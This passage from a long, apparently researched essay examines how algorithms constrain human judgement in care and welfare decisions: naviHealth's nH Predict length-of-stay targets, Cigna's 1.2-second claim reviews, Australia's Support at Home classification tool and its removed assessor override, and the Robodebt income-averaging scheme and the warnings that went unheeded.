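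Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said her supervisors held her to both figures. NaviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023. She said it was for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her case doesn't show that the company would fire someone only for missing the length-of-stay target. Other former employees said managers questioned people who repeatedly tried to extend stays and asked whether they needed retraining.

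A naviHealth spokesperson replied that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look into the reasons if someone missed the target, and would not apply it to an individual patient's care.

There is a reasonable case for some kind of target. Nursing homes used to profit by keeping patients for as long as Medicare would pay, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. One former case manager supported using the software for this reason. Several former employees said the prediction helped them understand patients' needs and objected only to how managers used it.

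### How a target cancels an override

Suppose the software predicts ten days for each of ten patients, and one of them turns out to need five more days of intravenous antibiotics. If the case manager gets him the five days and everyone else leaves on schedule, the total is 105 days, which is two over the 2022 limit and four over the 2023 limit. To stay within the 2023 limit, she needs the other nine patients to leave a combined four days early.

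If the predictions are right on average, she may manage this without harming anyone, because some patients will recover faster than expected. But if the software underestimates stays by 5% on average, a case manager who judged every case correctly would miss the target, and the company would be treating the software's error as hers. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", which include patients who soon go back to hospital. If naviHealth counted these like any other stay, a patient who became sicker and returned to hospital in the first week would have improved the case manager's figures.

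The pressure works in several steps:

1. The software projects a discharge date, and the case manager times her review to fit it.
2. She thinks the patient needs longer. Each day she adds raises her total.
3. Her manager sees the total and asks what she could have done differently.
4. After a few of these conversations, she asks for extensions only in the clearest cases and refers the rest to a medical director.
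5. The medical director, who has not met the patient, refuses further payment.

Nobody has to order her to follow the software, and she keeps the authority to disagree with it. The file shows that a licensed therapist referred the case and a licensed physician decided it. Like the caseworker with a fixed number of overrides in the model by Pokharel and colleagues, she has to ration her disagreement, and a 1% margin allows very little of it.

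NaviHealth also trained staff to put the burden of proof on the nursing home. In a training document, it suggested that if a nurse there argued that a patient was not safe to leave, the case manager point to the software's comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

Speaking up did not always help. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians were ending payment for patients the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some still on intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told the staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and advised them to keep documenting their cases. A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read the whole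 file.

Patients could appeal to an outside contractor, but a former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. She expected almost all of these reviews to end in another refusal. NaviHealth said a repeat refusal could be justified, for example if a discharge had been waiting on a wheelchair ramp that was now installed. Lynch said her supervisor also told her that too many of her patients were appealing. A case manager could therefore look bad either for extending a stay or for having a patient who appealed to extend it.

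Other naviHealth staff, the nurses and therapists who handled requests for admission to a nursing facility, lost the authority to approve requests for certain groups, including most people who already lived in nursing homes. They had to send these requests to a physician, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. In November 2023 managers lifted the restrictions and told staff to use more discretion. The company said physicians had handled these cases because they were complex, and that an internal review had found frontline staff could approve more of them.

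### The company's reply

UnitedHealth has consistently said that nH Predict guides care and does not decide coverage. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a naviHealth spokesperson as saying that the tool's length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only". It also reports that naviHealth's website advertised the money it saved insurers by restricting care. UnitedHealth Group's managers say in the sworn statements that only medical directors refuse coverage, and that these directors apply Medicare's criteria.

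This could be literally true and the former employees' complaint could still be valid. Software that never issues a refusal can help set the date of the review and determine what a case manager risks by approving more days. In at least one case, a naviHealth physician also cited the prediction. In 2019 the software estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days. A medical director cited that figure in arguing that she no longer qualified, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or use the toilet alone. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Walter had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so her case shows how a physician could use the tool but not what UnitedHealth's physicians do now.

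### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were refusing claims in batches without opening patients' files. The company's software first picked out claims for tests or treatments that Cigna would not pay for with the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors then signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

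Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review came after the treatment. Patients could still be billed for that treatment if Cigna refused the claim.

NaviHealth's case managers knew their patients but said it was not safe for them to act on that knowledge. Cigna's doctors had all the authority they needed but, according to ProPublica, knew nothing about the patient beyond what the software had flagged. Professionals need both knowledge and authority to be a safeguard, and a signature is evidence only that they had the authority.

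### What the Senate's figures measure

The most widely quoted figures on UnitedHealth come from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff. They found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for all kinds of care barely changed. The staff also published rates for two other large insurers:

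| Share of requests refused, 2019 → 2022 | Skilled nursing facilities | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term acute care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% |

These figures cover refusals to admit patients, whereas the staff targets concerned how long patients stayed after admission. UnitedHealth's sworn statements say that until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred a nursing-facility request to a physician, so the software may have influenced some admission decisions. But it is unlikely to explain the whole increase. About two-fifths of UnitedHealthcare's additional refusals were for the two kinds of hospital, where the company says it does not use nH Predict. Humana's refusal rate for nursing facilities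 fell slightly, although it was also a naviHealth customer.

The subcommittee's staff found better evidence of software's influence on reviewers in the 2021 minutes of a UnitedHealthcare committee. The committee's minutes described tests of another tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve and those that needed a human reviewer. The tests had led to faster reviews and more refusals. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. That is possible, but the higher refusal rate could also mean that reviewers had just become stricter.

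KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports more recent figures from the health department's inspector general. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests for nursing facilities. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 18% of those refusals, but won 95% of those appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF suggests that insurers may sometimes give in because an adverse ruling from an independent reviewer would hurt their quality ratings. Even so, when refusals are reversed this often on appeal, the insurers' review process is missing many of its own mistakes.

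### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients and families later joined the case. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the company uses the nH Predict algorithm to dictate coverage decisions, and that it disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from the algorithm's predictions. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has decided who is right.

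In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make decisions about care, and the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's requirements.

The surviving claims have made the treatment of staff part of the case. UnitedHealth argued that it should not have to hand over case managers' performance measures, since case managers cannot refuse coverage. But they can approve it, and pressure to approve less sends more patients to the physicians who can refuse. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge called the case managers' records "directly relevant". She ordered the company to produce documents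 since November 2017 on how case managers were evaluated, paid and disciplined, but did not decide whether the software determines coverage.

The case was still pending in September 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had given the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, and UnitedHealth Group had again denied the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs could not yet represent everyone they say the company harmed.

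### Laws about who decides

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity by each patient's circumstances and barred them from relying on software that ignores those circumstances. A federal judge had already ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that blanket rules could not replace it. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but cannot end care on the prediction alone. A clinician must reassess the patient first.

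The Senate subcommittee's staff objected that the agency had not explained how insurers should keep a prediction from influencing that reassessment. They recommended that each insurer's review committee write rules to prevent that influence. They noted that pressure on employees is often informal, and so unlikely to appear in computer code or official documents.

Several states have passed laws about who may refuse care. California's, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. It also bars software used in these reviews from relying solely on data about groups of patients. A 2025 Texas law forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make any part of a decision to refuse care. Laws in Nebraska and Arizona took effect in 2026. Nebraska's forbids refusals based solely on an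 algorithm, and Arizona's requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

These laws would do little for a naviHealth case manager who wants four more days for a patient while her supervisor wants her total back under 1%. The federal rule gives her a good argument to put to her supervisor, but it places the duty on the insurer, and the government enforces it through audits and penalties. The rule does not forbid the company from comparing her figures with the software's or dismissing her over the difference. The state laws mainly concern refusals, which she cannot issue. Most of them would also do little for naviHealth's patients, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

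A physician who reviews claims for a state-regulated insurer gets somewhat more help. Arizona's law would make it hard to defend signing a refusal after 1.2 seconds, and a doctor could cite it when asking for more time. But requiring doctors to use independent judgement does not prohibit insurers from punishing them for it. An insurer could also appear to comply by adding a statement that the physician had reviewed the file, while setting a quota that left no time to read it.

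General whistleblower laws may protect an employee who reports fraud against Medicare, but a disagreement about whether one patient needs four more days will rarely look like fraud. Some hospital nurses have tried to get protection through union contracts instead. Of the three former employees interviewed for STAT's article on the 1% target, only Lynch agreed to be named. The other two feared professional and legal consequences.

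## Australian aged care: assessors who may not change the result

In Australia, clinicians who assess older people for government-funded help at home enter each person's answers into software, and an algorithm turns them into a level of funding. Since 1 November 2025, the clinicians have not been able to raise or lower that level, even when they think it is wrong. NaviHealth's case managers, by contrast, could approve more days of care, even if their managers discouraged it.

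The programme, Support at Home, has eight levels of ongoing help, which can include cleaning, personal care and nursing visits. *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a guide from the care provider Trilogy Care, lists annual budgets from November 2025 of A$10,731 at the lowest level and A$78,106 at the highest. Each step up adds an average of about A$9,600 a year.

### How answers become a level

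An assessor, typically with a background in nursing or allied health, visits or phones the person. Officials told a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026 that a complex case could take up to three hours and that about 24% of assessments took place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a questionnaire that adapts to earlier answers and covers topics including mobility, cognition and daily tasks. When needed, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 established clinical tests, such as those for depression or incontinence.

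Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe how the algorithm then works through three layers:

1. It identifies what the person is able to do.
2. It assesses how well the person's needs are currently being met.
3. It adds "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support.

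The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the third layer's regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight. The result is one of the eight levels, a place in a separate home support programme, or a finding that the person is not eligible for continuing help at home. A second algorithm sets the person's priority.

Only answers in the tool's fixed fields affect the level. Assessors can also type free-text notes, but the algorithm does not use them. In trials, assessors told the department that they valued the notes. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, told the Senate hearing that it would not be practical for the algorithm to use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out how the person could use the funding. Suppose a man's daughter cooks and washes for him but is about to move abroad. If the questions cover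 only the help he gets now, he will appear well supported, and a note about her move could change his support plan but not his funding.

An assessment delegate, not the assessor, makes the formal decision after reviewing the completed assessment. The delegate usually works for the same organisation as the assessor. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), delegates with clinical training can approve every level of care. But they cannot approve a level of continuing home support that differs from the algorithm's.

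### How assessors lost the override

The department began work on the tool in 2020. In 2022 assessors tried it on actors playing older people and could override the result. A three-month national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments of real people, which the department used to develop the algorithm.

The department asked the consultants Taylor Fry whether the trial data were good enough for this purpose. In their review, one of the released papers, Taylor Fry advised that it was "prudent" to run a classification system for a period before it directly affected funding. Their advice covered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25, and they said it was outside their task to judge whether the tool could replace the human decision-maker. They also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants had taken the tests for incontinence and depression, probably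 because most did not need them, and assessors had rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial. Taylor Fry urged the department to validate the data further before acting on their advice.

The department partly followed this advice, because assessors used the tool for more than a year before its classifications became binding. But Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that evidence at another Senate hearing showed nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The two accounts are compatible if the 2023 trial tested the questions and the department built the final algorithm afterwards. Even if assessors' answers were reliable, that would not show that the algorithm turned them into the right level.

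In May 2025 the department published a guide that let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result. The manual that took effect on 1 November forbade them to adjust it for continuing home support. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, when journalists asked why the guidance had changed, the department replied that it had met assessment organisations beforehand to clarify the rules. Officials later told senators that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove assessors' ability to override the result. If so, the guide still allowed adjustments about a year after that decision.

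The released papers include talking points for officials who were phoning assessment organisations just before the change. The officials were to say that if an assessor planned to recommend continuing home support, the tool's result "must be accepted", because the rules set the criteria for each level and did not let assessors choose a different level. The department's prepared answers also ruled out overrides for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests.

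The override button stayed on the screen because assessors still needed it to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. An assessor who used it for anything else had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides regularly and raise any improper use with the assessor's employer as part of "contract management", although it promised to be supportive while staff adjusted.

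These contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. An assessment organisation that wants to keep its contract has good reason to stop its staff from overriding the tool, so the department does not need to discipline assessors itself. In Poland, counsellors were allowed to make changes, though the ministry could inspect each one. An Australian assessor who moves someone from level 3 to level 4 is breaking the department's instructions, however good her reasons.

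### The government's case for consistency

Greg Pugh, who heads the department's work on home support, told the April hearing that the old system "wasn't working". Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of approvals under the old programme were for level four, the top level, but in some parts of the country the share was as high as 60%. Pugh also said some people had received more funding than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion that had built up unspent. The department argues that because money for aged care is limited, a standard method shares it out more fairly.

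Lipsky's account of hurried officials gives good reason to expect the problem this argument describes. Discretion has harmed a client who gets less because of her postcode. But the figures are weaker evidence than they look because they don't compare people with similar needs. Some areas may have had older or sicker applicants, although that seems unlikely to explain a share of 60%. People may also leave money unspent because they can't find a care worker.

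An algorithm can also be consistently wrong. If it underrates the needs of everyone with a certain kind of dementia, it gives them all too little support. It also does not remove every difference between assessors. One may visit a woman at home and see unopened letters and spoiled food, while another phones her and hears that she is managing well. The algorithm applies the same rules to both sets of answers, but it cannot correct for how each assessor obtained them.

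### What assessors object to

Assessors complained that the change had reduced them to data entry. HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025) reports that some spent hours gathering details, such as how a person's cognitive decline raised their risk of falling, only for the tool to give the case a low priority. In one case, the tool found no impairment in a woman with vascular dementia who needed care around the clock. Some assessors were thinking of leaving the work. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026).

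These accounts come from people unhappy with the system and don't show how common such cases are. But the case of the woman with dementia is hard to explain as a reasonable difference of opinion. Either someone recorded her answers wrongly or the algorithm failed to detect a severe need, and a clinician who had met her would have noticed either error.

A result that is too low can also cost people more than the difference between two levels. HelloCare reports that people with complex needs who are placed at too low a level may start on an interim package worth only 60% of their assessed budget. At the November 2025 rates, someone who should be at level 5 but is placed at level 3 would start with about $13,200 a year instead of $23,800.

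Researchers have raised a more general objection. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. They can, but they can also partly cancel out when several tests measure related things. The article makes a stronger point when it says that no study shows how well the tool's assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. It also warns that the algorithm may systematically give people less than experts would, and without such a study the department can't show that this is wrong.

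### What the human decision-maker still decides

At the April hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked officials what the delegate was for if they couldn't override the tool. Atkinson replied that the delegate was "a point of check and balance", who made sure that the assessor had filled in the tool as trained. On Atkinson's account, the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately describe the person, and those answers then determine the funding level.

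This check is useful because wrong answers produce wrong levels. Delegates can also ask the department to correct an error within 42 days of a decision, and assessors still decide what to put in the support plan. But none of this helps when the algorithm assigns the wrong level from correct answers. Officials could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

The department has nevertheless emphasised the assessor's responsibility. When newspapers reported results that families considered cruel, its spokesperson replied that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" first. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, answered that the assessor's input might be right and the output entirely wrong. Assessors are in a "moral crumple zone"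 if they are blamed for results they were forbidden to change.

### What the review figures measure

A person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to review it. Officials gave the first figures at the April hearing, and Liao reports a later set.

| Since 1 November 2025 | Requests for review | Finalised | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
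| Reported 1 April 2026 | about 800 | 181 | 24 (13%) |
| Reported early June 2026 | 989 | 606 | 132 (22%) |

People had made only 170 such requests in all of 2024–25, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold. Publicity and the many other changes to the programme may have caused some of the increase.

The share of decisions that the department changed depends heavily on which cases count. By June, people had withdrawn 215 of the finalised requests, and the department had found that 102 had no legal standing. It had confirmed 92 decisions and changed 132, so it changed 59% of the decisions in those two categories. (The published categories leave 65 finalised requests unexplained.)

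These percentages don't measure the tool's error rate. People who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad result, but many frail people with a bad result will never ask. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than 1% led to a request. Reviewers also have to apply the Aged Care Rules, so they may be able to correct a wrong answer but not depart from the algorithm. In that case the figures would mostly leave out the errors that assessors complain about, in which correct answers produce the wrong level.

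### Changing the answers instead of the result

The government's first concessions did not reduce the algorithm's authority. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which can progress quickly, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. This is a sensible way to correct an error that affects a whole group, because nobody has to argue each case separately. But the charity MND Australia had been campaigning about the harm to its members (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026), and people with rarer conditions may have nobody to do that for them.

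From 29 June, delegates could return a completed assessment to the assessor for changes. Until then, the software locked an assessment as soon as the assessor finished it, even if she later noticed a mistake. She can now correct her answers and run the algorithm again, and the delegate sees both the old and new results. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a "workaround" that saved the department from admitting a problem, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

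The change fixes a real fault, since a typing error should not determine a person's care for months. But it also tempts assessors, as Polish job-centre counsellors were tempted, to slant the answers and so hide the tool's errors. An assessor who thinks level 3 is too low cannot choose level 4, but she can reconsider whether a client washes "with some help" or "with a lot of help". The department could watch for this by recording how often returned assessments end at a higher level and which answers changed.

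### The override bill

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when they judge it clinically wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give a right to reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm got it wrong.

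The Senate passed the bill in mid-2026, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had claimed the bill would cost $6–11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. The concern about waiting is reasonable, since the audit office reports that about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and reassessments would compete with those assessments.

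The cost estimate is harder to reconcile with the government's defence of the tool. At an average of $9,600 per person, $6 billion would pay to raise more than 600,000 people by one level for a year. Unless most of the money was for something else, such as reassessments, the government must have expected assessors to disagree with the algorithm very often. Yet Rae said a new check would probably affect only a "small number of people" whose needs the tool did not neatly capture.

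On the day of the vote, Rae promised that delegates would instead be able to refer a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could use their own discretion. Ruston objected that this was only a promise, whereas the bill would put the override into law. Both plans would let a human depart from the algorithm, but Rae's would move that power from the clinicians who assess people to the department that wants to limit spending.

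### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) said human oversight, transparency and review were essential to protect older people. MND Australia warned that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the main problem, the algorithm.

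The Ombudsman published the report on 26 October. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how their answers led to a result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated debt scheme. One called for a way to seek review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

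The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be correct, because the algorithm consists of rules and equations that a specialist could check, but the department had not published all of them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outsiders could use it to reproduce people's results.

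The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so it supports the complaint that the process was unfair more strongly than the complaint that the levels were too low. The department replied that it had drawn on the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

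The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

### The committee's report and the 2027 review route

Three days after Support at Home began, the Senate had asked its Community Affairs References Committee to examine the programme. The terms of reference, in the committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025), covered access to services, fees and the effect on hospitals, but did not name the algorithm. In an interim report in November 2026, the committee called for immediate changes to the law so that human assessors could override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The committee found that flawed scoring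 was causing severe delays in care. It also recommended a review of what older people pay towards their services, as Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports.

The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, which should report in the first half of 2027. The proposals differ mainly in who could depart from the algorithm's result.

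| | Who could change the level | On what grounds | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Nobody directly; assessors correct answers and rerun the tool | An error or omission in the answers | In use since 29 June |
| Ruston's bill | Qualified assessors | Clinical judgement that the result is wrong | Passed by the Senate, not yet law |
| Ombudsman's proposal | Assessment delegates | Clinically inappropriate, or against the person's best interests | "Noted" by the department |
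| Government's review route | The head of the department, under the minister's plan | Exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |

### How much discretion the evidence would justify

Nobody has measured how often the tool is wrong, how many of its errors assessors would catch, or how often they would change a correct result. Without those figures, nobody can show that an unrestricted override would make the levels more accurate. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low, but most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

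Assessors would probably also raise levels much more often than they lowered them, because they meet the client and do not have to pay for the care. Some English care managers in the 1990s had a similar incentive to describe clients as highly dependent. If the total budget stays the same, each unnecessary increase leaves less for people who are still waiting.

But the lack of evidence counts at least as strongly against the ban. The department made the algorithm's result binding without published evidence that it was more accurate than a clinician, and the consultants who reviewed its data had declined to say that the algorithm could work without a human decision-maker. In the worst cases, a mistaken ban would also do more harm than a mistaken override. If a delegate wrongly moves a client up one level, the programme loses about $9,600 a year. If nobody can correct a result of "no impairment"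 for a woman who needs constant care, she could be seriously hurt.

The evidence best supports giving clinically trained delegates a limited power to replace a clearly wrong result, provided they give written reasons. An assessor and a delegate would have to agree that the level was wrong, which would give some protection against one sympathetic or careless person. The threshold could be a difference of at least two levels, since two good clinicians might easily disagree by one. Delegates should be able to raise or lower the level, and the department should publish how often they do so.

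Sending every disputed case to the head of the department would probably be too slow. If delegates referred 2% of 200,000 assessments, the department would receive 4,000 cases a year, but it finalised only 606 reviews in the first seven months of the new system. A person with a fast-moving disease may not have time to wait.

The government could also measure the tool's errors without changing anyone's funding. Before seeing the algorithm's result, each assessor could record the level she would have chosen. These records would show how often assessors and the algorithm disagree, in which direction and about which conditions. Independent clinicians could then reassess a random sample of the disagreements, and researchers could check which of those clients later went into hospital or residential care. If most disagreements involved one condition, the department should change the algorithm, because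 a delegate can correct only the cases she sees. If they were spread across many conditions and the clinicians usually agreed with the assessor, that would be a good argument for the broader override in Ruston's bill.

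## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit affair: warnings from inside

An override would help an Australian assessor who sees that the algorithm has put one client at the wrong level. It would have done much less against Robodebt, which the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to demand repayments from people who had received welfare benefits, because the scheme's basic method of calculation was unlawful. Civil servants and lawyers said so before the scheme began, and others repeated the warning throughout the four years it ran.

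### How averaging created debts

Australian law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone didn't explain a difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be the whole tax year.

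Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. She earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The software averages this to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (invented figures), the software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the department demands A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

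The department had compared these records for years, but people used to check the results. The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, described the old process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Each year, compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the person involved and, if necessary, required the employer to give details. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement that it matched their earnings.

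Robodebt removed most of these checks. People now had to disprove the debt, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and managers told officers to send people to the website. In pilots, only about 40% of people had got in touch. By late January 2017 the online system had produced debts from averaged earnings for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through it.

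Putting the officers back would have defeated the purpose of the scheme. The department had found 866,857 possible overpayments over three years, but had only enough staff to review about 30,000 cases a year the old way.

### The advice of 2014

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. When Human Services described the idea to Social Services in October 2014, an official there asked for policy and legal advice. David Mason, an acting director, replied in November that the method was "flawed" because income was assessed by the fortnight under the law, and that he could not see how anyone could defend such debts before a tribunal or court. On 18 December an in-house lawyer advised, in a single cautious sentence, that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

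Both pieces of advice went to the Social Services staff who had asked for them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how slow staff were to pass the warning on. One official recalled thinking the proposal was laughable, and another said it was so bad it made him want to swear, but neither told Human Services. On 12 November a senior colleague wrote that Social Services would take the idea "off the table", but would tell Human Services only once the legal advice arrived. The advice then arrived, but nobody told Human Services before Christmas.

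Human Services staff had meanwhile decided for themselves that the law allowed averaging. In July, one of the department's lawyers had worried that the debts would be inaccurate and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. The director developing the plan thought this would "defeat the purpose". His team also recorded that averaging increased debts by 13%. In December, the team drafted a proposal for cabinet with a checklist stating that no new legislation was needed. The anti-corruption commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a Human Services lawyer about it.

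*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes a January 2015 email in which a Social Services manager told Human Services that his department did not support the robodebt proposal and that it was probably unlawful. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, learned from a February briefing that the law would have to change. He agreed that the two departments should work on the changes.

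By 3 March the warning had disappeared, and the cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. It said that no legislation was required and, falsely, that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The anti-corruption commission later found that Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for "business integrity", had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

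The 2014 advice was correct and early, but it failed because it could reach cabinet only through the people promoting the scheme. They also had a strong motive to leave it out, because a new law would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had already received benefits, and the Royal Commission thought parliament and the public would have opposed that.

### Colleen Taylor's emails

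Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, was one of the people whose checks the scheme replaced. In early 2016 she complained to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that a person owed nothing, and wrote that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act".

A year later Taylor emailed Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (the civil servant in charge) of Human Services, because she feared others were misleading Campbell about how much the calculation of debts had changed. The exhibit list of the Robodebt Royal Commission includes a draft reply to Taylor and an email with new information to add to it. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired in July 2017 after her warnings went unheeded. Averaging continued for more than two years after she left.

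Taylor had the knowledge that the argument for professional discretion relies on, and she used every channel she had inside the department. But the help desk could only explain procedures, and supervisors couldn't suspend a cabinet decision. Campbell could at least have asked the government to stop the scheme, but she led the department whose promised savings depended on it.

Macdonald reports that several other public servants told the commission anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some of them left. Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, is suing the government over how it treated her. She alleges that when she objected to averaging in 2016, her team leader told her to do the work, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). She also alleges that managers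 checked more of her work after she gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

### Lawyers and officials who gave way

By January 2017, newspapers were full of stories about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its in-house lawyers, who advised that Human Services could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a person did not provide better information, but cited no statute or court ruling. The Royal Commission found that the opinion was wrong and that somebody had pressured the lawyer.

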